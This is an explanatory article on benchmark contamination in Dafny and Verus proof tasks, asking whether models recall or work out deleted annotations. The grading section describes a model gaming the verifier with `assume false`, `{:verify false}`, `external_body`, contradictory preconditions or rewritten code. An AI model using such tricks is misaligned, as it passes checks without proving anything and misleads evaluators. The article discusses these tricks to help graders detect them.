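# Do language models recall or work out the proof annotations in Dafny and Verus benchmarks?

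## How a hint-removal task works and what counts as recall

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified for every possible input. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for code in Rust, a language used for low-level systems software. A source file for either tool contains the code that runs, a specification of what the code must achieve, and annotations that help the verifier prove that the code meets the specification. Annotations don't change what the program computes, but they are slow and difficult to write, so researchers now test whether large language models can write them.

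Many Dafny and Verus benchmark tasks start from a program that already verifies. The tester deletes its annotations and asks a model to make the program verify again. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) calls annotations "hints", so this is a hint-removal task. The programs usually come from public repositories, so the deleted annotations may be in the model's training data. If they are, the model can pass by recalling the old proof instead of working one out, and its score will be the same either way.

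### What the verifier needs from the programmer

A specification consists of preconditions, which follow the keyword `requires`, and postconditions, which follow `ensures`. The caller must make sure the preconditions are true, and the code must then make sure the postconditions are true when it finishes. Dafny and Verus turn each program into a list of logical goals and pass them to Z3, an SMT solver (a type of automatic prover).

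SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are the solver's built-in rules for integers, arrays and the like. The solver takes some facts and a goal, and looks for values of the variables that make every fact true and the goal false. If it can show that no such values exist, the goal follows from the facts. For instance, given x ≥ 1 and y = x + 1, no integers make y ≥ 2 false, so y ≥ 2 must hold.

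SMT solvers do much of the proving automatically. According to the overview of Verus, they can handle basic properties of booleans and integer arithmetic, but they usually cannot carry out a proof by induction. Loops need induction because they may run any number of times. The proof has to show that whatever is true after some number of iterations is still true after one more.

The programmer supplies the missing idea as a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and again after every round. Notes for a University of Maryland course on Dafny give the underlying rule, which carries the name of the computer scientist Tony Hoare. Write {P} code {Q} for "if P is true before the code runs, Q is true afterwards". Then:

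> If {P and b} body {P}, then {P} while b do body {P and not b}.

Here b is the loop's guard, the condition for running the loop body again, and P is the invariant. When Dafny applies the rule, according to its FAQ, the verifier gives arbitrary values to all the variables the loop may change and then assumes only the invariant. The verifier therefore loses whatever the programmer leaves out of the invariant, apart from a few very basic properties.

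An assertion has a smaller job, which is to give the solver an intermediate step. Sometimes the solver cannot prove C directly from A, but can prove B from A and then C from B. Writing `assert B` at the right line makes the solver prove B there and lets it use B from then on, as Dafny's advice on difficult proofs explains. A programmer can also do this by calling a lemma, a fact with its own separate proof. *AutoVerus* (2024), which describes a system for generating Verus proofs, includes a digit-counting loop that needs several invariants and two assertions. Verus checks these assertions before the program runs, unlike Rust's own `assert!`, which checks a condition while the program is running.

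### A worked example

The following Dafny method adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same program to introduce the language.

```
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0                    // precondition
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2       // postcondition: the promise
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n            // bounds on the counter
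    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2   // the sum so far
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The verifier must check the invariants at entry, across one iteration of the loop, and at exit. At entry, i and s are both 0. The precondition gives 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n, and 0 = 0 · 1 / 2 holds by arithmetic.

For the round, suppose that both invariants are true and that i < n. The body raises i by 1. Since i and n are whole numbers and i was below n, the new value is at most n, so the bounds survive. The body then adds the new i to s, which gives

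i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.

That is the formula for the sum so far, with i + 1 in place of i.

When the loop stops, its guard is false, so i ≥ n. The bounds also give i ≤ n, so i = n. Substituting n for i in the formula gives s = n(n + 1)/2, which is the promise. Dafny must also show that the loop stops, and it does this automatically by picking n − i as a quantity that shrinks every round and never drops below zero.

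The hint-removal task deletes the two `invariant` lines and gives the model everything else. In DafnyBench, nothing marks where text is missing. The model is instructed to return the complete program with the strongest possible annotations filled back in, without changing any of the given lines.

Dafny fails to verify the stripped version, although the code is still correct. After the loop, Dafny can in effect assume only that i ≥ n about the counter. The values n = 3, i = 3 and s = 100 satisfy that condition but violate the postcondition. The real loop never reaches these values, but Dafny cannot rule them out without the invariants. The error message has the form "a postcondition could not be proved on this return path", which Loughridge and colleagues show for a binary search without its invariants.

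The model must restore both lines for the proof to succeed. The bounds on i alone don't constrain s, and the formula for s alone doesn't rule out i reaching 5 when n is 3, which would make s 15 instead of 6. In DafnyBench, a model that fails gets the error message back and can try again, up to a total of ten attempts, so a later answer may depend on the verifier's feedback as well as on memory or reasoning.

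### How graders decide that an answer passes

An answer should pass if the program verifies, the code and specification are unchanged, and the model has not bypassed the proof. The standard way to bypass it is to add `assume false`. An `assume` statement adds a fact without proof, and anything can be proved from a false fact. When Loughridge and colleagues put `assume false` at the top of their binary search and left out the invariants, Dafny reported 0 errors.

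Keeping the code unchanged matters just as much. A model could replace the loop in Sum with `s := n * (n + 1) / 2;`. The specification would be intact, there would be no `assume`, and Dafny would accept the result without any invariants, but the model would have proved nothing about the loop. DafnyBench's written rule protects only the `requires` and `ensures` lines and bans two workarounds, `assume false` and `{:verify false}`. The ban on changing the code is in the prompt instead.

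Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) point out in *DafnyPro* that models that regenerate a whole file can alter its logic, for example by changing a variable's starting value, and that DafnyBench's checkers miss some of these cases. Their checker uses Dafny's parser to strip the annotations from the answer and requires the rest to match the original exactly.

Breen and colleagues take a looser approach. They require every original `requires` and `ensures` clause to reappear in the answer, and they use text search to reject a list of ways to bypass the verifier. These checks can miss an added clause. For example, adding `requires n < 0` to Sum makes the preconditions contradict each other, so no input satisfies them and every goal is trivially true. The last stage of their process, in which a language model reviews the file for cheating that the fixed checks miss, would have to catch this.

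Verus has the same weak points under other names. Its guide to writing proofs with language models lists `assume`, `admit`, and the tags `external_body` and `axiom`, all of which a text search can find. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* explains that putting `external_body` on a proof function turns the function's conclusion into an axiom. A checker needs a parser to detect changes to the code or specification precisely. Anyone judging a score should ask about these checks before asking about recall, because an answer that gets past them involves neither recall nor a proof.

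### Where a valid proof can come from

If the checks are sound and the answer passes, the annotations prove the program correct. Passing doesn't show where the annotations came from, because the verifier gives two identical files the same result even if one model copied its proof and the other derived it.

The wording of an answer is limited evidence of recall, because many different annotations pass. In Sum, `2 * s == i * (i + 1)` works as well as the original formula. In a more extreme example from the Verus guide, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved a small lemma about sequences with a long case analysis, when an empty proof would also have verified. A passing answer may therefore look nothing like the original annotations (the ones the program's authors wrote and the benchmark deleted), or it may match them by coincidence.

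Exposure means that the model's training text included the original annotations. It does not show that the model remembers them. Verbatim recall means reproducing the original annotations from training, word for word or nearly so. Adapted recall means reusing a remembered proof after renaming its variables, rewording it or translating it into another language.

Lookup means finding the original annotations during the test, in files, search results or supplied examples, rather than in the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training). The Verus guide includes part of a log in which GPT-5-mini, without a copy of Verus's standard library, searched the web while trying to prove a lemma about sets. If the search had returned the proof, that would have been lookup.

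It is less clear whether using supplied examples counts as recall. *DafnyPro* retrieves hints from a hand-made library, and Breen and colleagues cite its results as 86.2% of DafnyBench with the library and 76.2% without it. Some of that gain could be lookup if the library contains the tested programs' own annotations, but not if it contains only general proof patterns, which the model would still have to apply to each program.

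Reasoning here means working out sufficient annotations from the code and specification. The model may use general knowledge of how proofs work, but not a remembered or supplied copy of this proof. The term does not refer to any particular process inside the model.

### Three hard cases

Some invariants are so natural that any expert would write them. Dafny's introductory guide teaches readers to find invariants by working backwards from the postcondition. In its Fibonacci example, the postcondition is that b is the nth Fibonacci number, and the invariant is that b is the ith. Replacing n with i in Sum's postcondition likewise gives the original formula, character for character.

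The formula is also widely published. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) contains nearly the same method with the same two invariants, and *Loop Invariants*, a tutorial for Prusti, another Rust verifier, uses a close variant of the problem. A model that returns the original lines for Sum might be reciting or deriving them, and the output doesn't show which, so the sensible verdict is "undecided". A match starts to count as evidence of recall when it includes something the program does not dictate, such as an assertion the proof doesn't need.

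Translation between the two languages is harder to classify. Verus' *Loops and invariants* works through the same sum in Rust. Two of its invariants, `idx <= n` and a statement that `sum` equals `triangle(idx)`, are the Dafny ones with different names. The function `triangle` defines the sum. A model that remembered the Dafny proof could reuse these invariants in Verus, which would be adapted recall.

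The Verus proof needs more than the Dafny one because its numbers are 32-bit integers, which overflow at 2³², while Dafny's `int` has no upper limit. A precondition already states that the final total stays below 2³², but the programmer must repeat this as a loop invariant because Verus by default checks a loop separately from the function around it. Inside the loop, an assertion backed by a lemma shows that the next addition is safe. The Dafny version has none of this. If a model remembered the Dafny proof and produced the whole Verus proof, it would have adapted part of its answer from memory and got the rest from somewhere else, so a passing answer can be only partly recalled.

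Applying a technique learned in training counts as reasoning, while reproducing a remembered proof counts as recall. For example, consider a method that adds up cubes, with the postcondition s = (n(n + 1)/2)², and assume that no annotated version of it was in the training data. A model can find the invariant it needs, s = (i(i + 1)/2)², by working backwards from the postcondition. A workable test for recall is whether a particular stored proof would pass with only renaming, rewording or translation. Sum's invariants would not pass here because they contain the wrong formula for cubes.

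### What it takes to show that recall raised a score

The claim that recall inflated a model's score combines three claims about the tasks it solved: that the original annotations were in its training data, that the model can retrieve them when it sees the stripped program, and that it would have failed without them. Each of the first two can be true while the next is false.

A model may be trained on a file but retain too little of it to recall it later. Dafny code is relatively rare. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 120,000 Dafny files, compared with 400 million Python files. A student's homework proof might appear only once in a training set, among an enormous amount of other text.

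A model can also retrieve annotations from memory without depending on that memory. It might have memorized Sum's invariants and also be able to derive them, in which case it would still solve the task without the memory. Some tasks need no annotations at all. Dafny verifies about 27% of the DafnyBench programs without any of the removed annotations, so recall cannot explain a pass on those, however well the model knows the originals.

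Suppose that a model solves 100 tasks. The original annotations for 90 of them were in its training data, it can retrieve the annotations for 30 of those 90, and it would have failed 10 of those 30 without the memory. Its score is then too high by 10 tasks, not 90. Loughridge and colleagues warn that scraping GitHub may artificially inflate some models' abilities, but scraping is evidence only that the annotations were in the training data. Researchers need to test directly whether the model can retrieve the annotations, by checking whether it can reproduce the original text, and whether it needs them, by measuring how it does on programs where that text is unavailable or no longer works.

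A model can look up a proof online during a test even if the proof was not in its training data, so using a program published after training ended does not prevent lookup. To rule lookup out, a tester has to control the files, search tools and examples the model can access.

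## Why benchmarks made by deleting proofs are exposed

A hint-removal benchmark's exposure depends on where its builders found the verified programs and how much of each file they left in the prompt.

### Building DafnyBench

Loughridge and colleagues began with every public Dafny file that GitHub's search returned from before the end of 2023, about 15,000. Many were near-copies, and a deduplication script cut the set to about 5,000. The script breaks each file into short runs of adjacent symbols. For a pair of files, it estimates what fraction of the runs found in either file appear in both. If the fraction is high enough, it keeps only one of the files.

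The team then ran Dafny on the remaining files and dropped those that failed to verify. It also excluded files from Clover, a small collection of textbook programs, because Clover already had a benchmark format. That left 1,112 files. Of these, 374 had no `ensures` clause and so had no specification of their results, and 459 had no assertions or invariants to delete. The two groups overlap, and dropping both left 556 files.

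The team also added 62 programs from Clover and 164 from dafny-synthesis, bringing the total to 782. Both sources were already public benchmarks. The dafny-synthesis programs are simple Python exercises that GPT-4 had translated into Dafny, so if a GPT-4 model returns the original annotations for one of them, it may just be writing the proof the same way it did the first time.

Dafny verifies 113 of the scraped files, 23 of the Clover programs and 72 of the translated ones without annotations. Of the 574 programs that need annotations, 443 (77%) come from the GitHub scrape. So most of the tasks where recall could make a difference come directly from public repositories.

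Loughridge and colleagues list those repositories by name. Many look like coursework or practice, such as `assertive-programming-assignment-1` and `dafny-exercises`, and a few hold research systems. The team warns about contamination and asks that models tested on DafnyBench should "ideally not be trained on data from the repositories". A researcher who trains a model from scratch can follow this request, but someone who tests a commercial model usually can't check its training data. The request also came too late for the five models in the paper, which already existed.

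Leaving out the listed repositories would not remove every copy either. The team also published the full GitHub scrape and suggested training on the files outside the benchmark, but it could not give strong guarantees about how similar those files are to the test programs. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write missing Dafny specifications and annotations, advises caution because large general-purpose models may have seen DafnyBench programs or related ones during training.

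### The prompt as a cue

A benchmark made by deleting proofs from public programs has answers that were available before the test began, while a tester who writes a new problem can keep the answer private. The prompt is the public file with a few lines missing. The average DafnyBench program has 1,916 characters, of which 261 are annotations, so the model receives about 86% of the original text. DafnyBench deletes only `assert` and `invariant` statements and keeps variable names, lemmas and calls to those lemmas.

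Language models produce text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from what comes before it. A DafnyBench answer must be the complete program, so the model copies out the given lines in order. When it reaches the first loop with missing invariants, it has just written nearly the same text that came before those invariants in the original file. If the model memorized any of the file during training, repeating that text is a good way to trigger recall.

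The stripped program in the prompt makes recall somewhat less likely, because it shows the loop's opening brace straight after the header, with no annotations between them. But the instructions state that annotations are missing. The prompt doesn't mark where they belong, which makes the task harder for a model that has to work out the proof, but not for one that can reproduce the annotations and their positions from memory.

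A prompt is a better cue for recalling a proof when its text is distinctive. A header like `while i < a.Length` appears in too many programs to identify any one file, whereas a method with odd variable names and a unique specification may identify exactly one. A model is less likely to have memorized an obscure proof, but if it has, the prompt identifies that proof more precisely.

The DafnyBench release (Loughridge et al.) increases the exposure by including a `ground_truth` version of every program beside its `hints_removed` version, along with the tested models' own attempts to fill in the annotations. A later model trained on this release has each problem together with its answer in its training data, in almost the form used in testing.

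A benchmark can use public programs without this problem if the proofs it asks for were never public. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025) tests whether models can find the extra lemmas needed for induction proofs about hardware. Some of its examples have been online long enough to be in training data, but the paper reports no known published lemmas that would solve them. Several of its source collections were made for a different task, so nobody had a reason to write such lemmas. The paper reports more concern about a collection whose original task was closer to its own, since loop invariants for those programs may exist online.

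*Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) uses problems whose answers are less directly available in public text. It starts from public, annotated programs for Why3, another verification tool. The model must prove the logical goals that Why3 generates from those programs, after a further step makes the goals harder. Verification tools normally discard such goals after use, and existing automatic provers fail on most of the harder versions, so there was no proof to leak. Remembering the annotated source file would be of little use there, whereas in DafnyBench that file is the answer.

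### What the Verus benchmarks took from public code

The team that built *AutoVerus* also built Verus-Bench, a set of 150 proof tasks from four sources. *AutoVerus* describes how the team chose them:

| Source | Tasks | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 78 | Dafny versions of basic Python exercises, which the team translated into Verus |
| Diffy | 38 | C programs for testing loop verification, which the team translated into Rust |
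| Misc | 23 | Programs from Verus tutorials and libraries |
| Clover | 11 | Textbook programs with Verus versions by Clover's own authors |

All 150 Verus-Bench tasks are hint-removal tasks. The benchmark excludes 88 candidate programs because Verus could verify them without annotations, so every task needs a proof, which is not the case in DafnyBench.

According to the team, no Verus proofs were public during the project for the MBPP and Diffy tasks, which make up 116 of the 150. Proofs for the 11 Clover tasks came out in late spring 2024, which the team considers too late to have affected the models it used. The team names only three of the 23 Misc tasks as a concern, all based on examples in the online Verus tutorial, but it also describes all 23 as programs that had appeared in Verus tutorials or libraries. On these figures, between 14 and 34 tasks had a public Verus proof by the end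 of the project.

The count is higher if it includes proofs in other languages. The 78 MBPP tasks and the 11 Clover tasks began as verified Dafny programs, and DafnyBench includes programs from the same two collections. So 89 of the 150 tasks had a Dafny proof that a model might adapt, even if no Verus proof was available.

*AutoVerus* also tried to extract small tasks from real Verus systems, but the functions depended on too much other code. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, which uses eight open-source systems, including a memory allocator, a storage system and an operating system's page table. For each function that needed a proof, they had Verus log every definition it used while checking the function. They then used the log to assemble the function and everything it depends on into a single file that Verus could verify by itself.

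They then deleted the proof annotations from that file and had Verus accept the specifications of all the other functions without checking them, so only the target function needs a proof. This produced 849 tasks. In 460 of them, the original proof relied on helper lemmas. The normal version of these tasks keeps the statement of each lemma and deletes its proof, while a harder version deletes the lemmas altogether.

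The average VeruSAGE-Bench file has 954 lines, of which about 43 are proof annotations on the target function that the model must restore. The prompt therefore contains over 95% of the verified file. This is a larger share than in DafnyBench, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because one counts lines and the other characters. But the file as a whole is a less familiar cue, because Yang and colleagues built it from definitions scattered across a project, so the text around the function is arranged differently from the public source.

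Of the benchmark's 849 tasks, 692 come from projects whose code was public when the tests began. The other 157 come from the operating system Atmosphere, whose code was not yet public. Yang and colleagues have since released all the tasks and the full logs of the models' attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 797 of the tasks, so a future model could learn working proofs for most of the benchmark from these logs, even if its developer excluded all eight original repositories from the training data. The model would be recalling another model's proofs instead of the original annotations, but its score would rise in the same way. Microsoft's *Verus Proof Synthesis Leaderboard* tracks progress with both Verus-Bench and VeruSAGE-Bench, which gives developers another reason to collect this material.

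### How one proof can affect several scores

Other researchers have reused DafnyBench's programs in new datasets. *AlphaVerus* (2024) describes a system that translates verified Dafny programs into Verus. In one example, a Dafny method computes a term of a number sequence R using a loop with the invariants `0 <= i <= n` and `r == R(i)`, and a model writes the corresponding Verus program. Yang and colleagues trace these translations to DafnyBench and count 247 tasks in the resulting benchmark. Recalling the Dafny proofs and adapting them to Verus could help a model solve these tasks.

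*AlphaVerus* checks for contamination by giving a model the example programs used in prompts and asking it whether any of them is at least 50% similar to a given test program. This can catch an answer accidentally supplied as an example, but not one that was in the tested model's training data.

A single program can also turn into many tasks. *DAISY* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2025) makes 448 test cases from DafnyBench by deleting assertions. It deletes one assertion in 236 cases, two in 184, and all of them (at least three) in 28. Suppose a method has five assertions and Dafny rejects it if any one is missing. It yields five cases with one deletion, ten with two, and one with all five, or 16 in total. A model that remembers the method could pass all 16. Most of the prompts are also stronger cues than DafnyBench's own, because they still contain the loop invariants and the remaining assertions.

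Silva and colleagues accept that memorization may have inflated their results. But they note that models did better when the prompt included relevant examples, which suggests that the answers depend on the prompt. This is evidence that recall doesn't explain all the results, though a model could still use the examples for some tasks and its memory for others.

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) test "vericoding", in which the model receives only a specification and must write the code as well as its proof. To make tasks from DafnyBench, they split the larger files into single methods, deleted the code and proofs, and translated the specifications into Verus and into Lean, a language for writing machine-checked proofs. After quality checks, they had 443 tasks in Dafny and 440 each in Verus and Lean. Deleting the code makes the prompt a weaker cue for recalling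 the original file, but that file still contains a complete answer to the Dafny version.

Bursuc and colleagues describe 6,174 of their tasks as new and unseen. By their own breakdown, these include 882 Verus and Lean translations of DafnyBench specifications, counted before quality checks. Those specifications may be new in Verus or Lean, but the original Dafny programs and their proofs had been public for at least a year.

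Benchmarks scored separately in the same paper may share programs. *DafnyPro* lists DafnyBench, Clover and a Dafny version of MBPP as separate benchmarks. Its MBPP set has 164 programs, the same number that DafnyBench took from dafny-synthesis, and its Clover set has 63, one more than DafnyBench took from Clover. If these are the same programs, nearly everything in the two smaller benchmarks is also in DafnyBench. High scores on all three would then be weaker evidence of general skill than high scores on three independent benchmarks, because one remembered proof could raise two of the scores.

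### How rare is Dafny and Verus text?

Dafny code is rare, which is a good reason to expect models to forget much of this material. Breen and colleagues counted about one Dafny file on GitHub for every 3,300 Python files. Each training text changes a model's weights only slightly, so a model is less likely to remember a proof that appears once or twice than one that appears hundreds of times.

Verus code is rarer still. *AutoVerus* reports that there were fewer than ten Verus projects on GitHub when it was written, compared with hundreds for Dafny. Without the AutoVerus system, GPT-4o failed all three tasks based on the online Verus tutorial, where it could have seen worked solutions. The paper suggests that there may be too little Verus text online for models to "remember or understand". The failures are some direct evidence against recall, but they cover only three tasks and a model from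 2024.

Rarity doesn't protect every proof equally. Deduplication reduced the DafnyBench scrape from about 15,000 files to 5,000, or an average of about three similar files for each one kept. A standard exercise such as binary search may appear in dozens of course repositories. The copies removed from the benchmark remained on GitHub, where companies could still collect them for training.

Dafny text has also become more common. The scrape found about 15,000 files from before the end of 2023, and Breen and colleagues found about 120,000 two and a half years later. The two searches may have counted files differently, and neither shows how many of the newer files are copies of benchmark programs. Still, a model trained in 2026 could have seen far more Dafny than the models in the DafnyBench paper. That text could include the benchmark's release and some of the datasets made from it.

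Some evidence suggests that newer models memorize less of what they see. *ASAD* (2026), a paper about debugging agents, cites measurements on Defects4J, a widely used collection of real Java bugs. They cover how predictable the benchmark's code was to each model and how accurately the model could continue it, five tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Models in the Llama 3 and Mistral families, which had much larger training budgets than older models, handled the benchmark much as they handled unfamiliar code, while older models had reproduced parts of it word for word. This result is encouraging, but Defects4J is in Java and neither model family is at the frontier today, so it is a reason to measure memorization in Dafny instead of assuming it.

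The low repair rates in *ASAD* don't rule out memorization. The paper also argues that its models can't have been retrieving memorized fixes, because they would then have repaired nearly all the bugs, and the best rate was 32.5%. But a model that had memorized a tenth of the fixes could score higher on that tenth and still fail most of the benchmark.

Dafny files might reach a model through public collections of training code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a collection that draws on the Software Heritage archive and covers 619 programming languages. *The Stack v3* is a direct crawl of GitHub as it stood in August 2025, with 713 languages and 173 million repositories. GitHub's search recognizes Dafny as a language, so collections this broad probably include it. A tester would have to search the collections to confirm whether they contain a benchmark's files.

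Licences affect which code enters training data. The first version of BigCode's *The Stack* includes only permissively licensed code, and a filtered edition of its successor, *Stack V2*, includes only openly licensed repositories. Most of the repositories that DafnyBench used have no licence, so these filters should exclude them. But Loughridge and colleagues released the benchmark on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 and GPL licences, and the copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists only Apache 2.0, which is permissive. A student's proof that a filter excludes in its original repository could therefore still enter the training data as part of DafnyBench.

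The Stack v3 is for training models on whole repositories instead of isolated files. If it includes the DafnyBench repository, a model could see a stripped program and its completed version in the same stretch of training text. That would teach it the link between the two more directly than seeing only the completed version would.

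## Checking whether the annotations were in the training data

Few companies disclose what their commercial models were trained on, so outsiders have to judge indirectly whether a proof was in the training data. They can compare the date the proof became public with the model's training cutoff, or search open collections of code for the proof's text. They can then remove the tasks whose proofs seem to have been included and recompute the score.

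### Comparing publication dates with training cutoffs

A model can't have learned a proof from text that appeared after its training cutoff. If the proof appeared before the cutoff, it may have been in the training data, but the dates alone can't confirm that.

*AutoVerus* uses dates to argue that leaked proofs had little effect on its results. The 116 Diffy and MBPP tasks had no public Verus proofs during the project. The 11 Clover proofs came out in late spring 2024, and the experiments used versions of GPT-4o dated 15 February and 13 May that year. The paper also reports that GPT-4o alone failed the three tasks based on the online Verus tutorial.

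The argument is convincing for the 116 tasks, as long as the only concern is Verus proofs. It is a little less certain for Clover, because the team gives version dates rather than training cutoffs, and 13 May is close to "late spring". But a model's cutoff can't be later than its version date, and was probably some months earlier. In *BenchChecker*, a study of exposure in bug-fixing benchmarks, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) assume a cutoff three months before a model's release when the company publishes none.

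The Clover dates also don't rule out exposure for every model the team tried. One was a version of DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. AutoVerus proved 23 of 30 sampled tasks with DeepSeek-R1 and 26 with GPT-4o, but only two of the tasks came from Clover, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a benefit from exposure.

The three tutorial failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they could easily be chance. GPT-4o on its own failed 12 of the 23 tasks in the Misc group, which includes these three, so three tasks picked at random from that group would all be failures about one time in eight.

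More seriously, the argument considers only Verus proofs. The 89 MBPP and Clover tasks already had public Dafny proofs, which a model could have recalled and adapted. To rule this out, a tester would have to compare the model's training cutoff with the date of the earliest public proof of each task in any language.

A remembered Dafny proof may supply only part of the Verus proof, as with Sum. According to *AutoVerus*, 43 of the 78 MBPP tasks can't be proved with loop invariants alone. But finding the invariants may be the hard part of a task, so even partial recall could decide whether the model passes.

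Checking dates also can't detect knowledge that people pass to the model through prompts. The team kept the designers of AutoVerus separate from the people who prepared the MBPP and Clover tasks, but the designers already knew some of the Diffy and Misc tasks. The advice they wrote into the prompts could reflect that knowledge even if the model had never seen the proofs.

The argument is even weaker for newer models, because the team has since published Verus-Bench, and a model with a later cutoff could have seen proofs for any of the 150 tasks. Dates help even less with DafnyBench. Its GitHub programs all date from before the end of 2023, and the full benchmark was released in 2024. Wu and colleagues note that nearly all the leading models they studied, apart from GPT-4, have cutoffs in 2024 or later. Dates therefore can't rule out that a current model has seen any given DafnyBench task.

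### How a text search works

A text search looks for the proof itself in a collection that companies may have used for training. The usual method, n-gram overlap, checks whether the two share a run of n consecutive tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, used runs of 13 words to find benchmark text in the model's training data. Recent work on verified code has used runs of ten tokens, where a token is a name, a number or a punctuation mark.

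The second invariant from Sum, `invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2`, has 12 tokens if `==` counts as one, so it contains three 10-grams, which start at the first, second and third tokens. Coverage is the share of these 10-grams that the search finds in the collection.

| Line in the collection | 10-grams found |
|---|---|
| `invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2` | 3 of 3 |
| `invariant total == i * (i + 1) / 2` | 1 of 3 |
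| `invariant s == k * (k + 1) / 2` | 0 of 3 |
| `invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)` | 0 of 3 |

All four lines express the same idea, and a model that had learned any of them could adapt it to Sum. The search finds the exact copy but misses the version with a renamed counter and the version without the division. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) identifies this as a general weakness of n-gram overlap, which is simple and fast but can miss a copy after small changes to the text.

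In a hint-removal task, the tester should search the training data for the deleted annotations, with just enough of the surrounding code to identify them. Most of the original file is still in the prompt, so a search for the whole file could show high coverage without finding any of the deleted annotations. This could happen if the training data included a course's starter file, which might contain a method and its specification but leave the proof to the student. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) makes the same distinction for ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, where a question can overlap heavily with the training data without the answer being there.

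### What two searches found

In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) searched for 10-gram matches between the Lean solutions in their 189-task benchmark and The Stack, BigCode's collection of about 550 million entries of public code. They found no matches and concluded that there was "no risk of direct contamination".

The search supports a narrower conclusion. Ye and colleagues translated 108 of their 189 tasks from public Dafny programs, 49 from Dafny versions of MBPP exercises and 59 from Clover. A search for exact Lean text would not find the Dafny proofs. The benchmark also has reference proofs for only 46 tasks, so there was no proof to search for in the other 143. And The Stack dates from 2022, whereas OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model in the study, came out in 2025.

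In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched the 2,664,230 files in the Rust part of The Stack for overlap with a benchmark of 1,006 Verus tasks with newly written proofs. Mean coverage was 28.1% for the executable code, 6.1% for the specifications and 0.7% for the proofs. Coverage exceeded 50% for 83 of the code solutions, including 11 above 80%, but for none of the specifications or proofs.

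The code figures show that the search can find overlap when the collection contains similar text, but not that it would find a published Verus proof. Work on Verus began only about three years before *AutoVerus* was written, so a collection from 2022 would contain very little Verus code. Even a well-known Verus proof from 2024 would probably have had coverage close to zero.

A tester can check for this problem by running the same search on proofs known to be public, such as those in the Verus tutorial. If the search misses those too, low coverage for the benchmark is little evidence that its proofs were absent from the training data. VeriContest's proofs were written recently, which is better evidence against exposure than the overlap figure.

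### Missed copies and false alarms

Finding no match in an open collection can mislead if the collection is old. It can also mislead because nobody outside the company behind a commercial model knows how closely the collection resembles the model's training data. The company may have collected files later, accepted licences that the collection excludes, or used websites and documents as well as repositories. A match is also uncertain evidence, because the company may have filtered out a file that the collection kept.

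Finding the right repository in a collection also doesn't show that the finished proof is there. Wu and colleagues searched The Stack v2, a larger successor to The Stack, for the 12 repositories behind SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real Python bugs. They found all 12, but only 78.9% of the benchmark's bug fixes. A collection could likewise contain a version of a Dafny repository saved before its author finished the proof.

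Common annotations cause the opposite error. The loop in Sum begins with these two lines:

```
while i < n
  invariant 0 <= i <= n
```

Together they have ten tokens, so they form one 10-gram. Many unrelated Dafny programs count from 0 to n in the same way, and any of them would produce a match. A match would show that the model may have seen this idiom, but not that it had seen this proof.

Xie and colleagues found similar false alarms in their own results. The 11 code solutions with over 80% coverage are all short, standard answers that programmers could easily write independently. The longest match among the proofs, at 141 tokens, was a line of dashes in a comment. Without it, the longest match was 37 tokens.

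Longer search strings reduce false alarms but don't suit short annotations. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching internet-scale text, uses strings of 50 characters. It labels an item "clean" if less than 20% of its strings appear in that text and "dirty" if at least 80% do. The bounds invariant in Sum has 21 characters, so any 50-character string containing it would also include neighbouring code. A DafnyBench program has 261 characters of annotations on average, so a few common lines could change its label. A tester should therefore read the matches, and give more weight to an unusual assertion or a long run of annotations than to a standard loop bound.

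Nobody appears to have published an overlap search for DafnyBench or VeruSAGE-Bench. For DafnyBench, a tester could search for the deleted lines in The Stack v2, which has a September 2023 cutoff, and then in The Stack v3, which dates from August 2025. The older collection could contain copies from the original repositories, and the newer one could also contain the benchmark's own release. For VeruSAGE-Bench, the tester should search for each target function's proof separately, because Yang and colleagues assembled the task files from code scattered across each project. A whole file could match poorly even if the collection contained every part of it.

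### Rescoring without the exposed tasks

The simplest way to estimate the effect of tasks marked as exposed is to remove them and recompute the score. Wu and colleagues did this for bug-fixing systems. One system, built on the model Doubao-Seed, had fixed 394 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, or 78.8%. After they removed the tasks that looked exposed, 174 remained, and the system had fixed 130 of them, or 74.7%. The score fell by 4.1 percentage points, or 5.2% of the original score.

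A drop like this may come from the exposed tasks being easier rather than from recall, since popular exercises are often simple and are copied more. If the exposed tasks are harder, removing them can raise the score and hide an effect of recall.

Comparing success rates on tasks with and without public Dafny proofs can be misleading, as the results in *AutoVerus* show. GPT-4o on its own proved 51 of the 89 MBPP and Clover tasks (57%), which had public Dafny proofs, but only 5 of the 38 Diffy tasks (13%), which the team had translated from C. One would expect this gap if the model were adapting Dafny proofs from memory. But the full AutoVerus system, using the same model, proved 79 of the 89 MBPP and Clover tasks (89%) and all 38 Diffy tasks.

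Recall of Dafny proofs can't explain why the gap reversed. The Diffy tasks need complicated loop invariants, which AutoVerus's prompts and repair steps help the model find, while many MBPP tasks also need other kinds of annotation. So most of the difference between the groups may come from the type of proof the tasks need. The model could still have adapted some of the Dafny proofs, but this split can't show how many.

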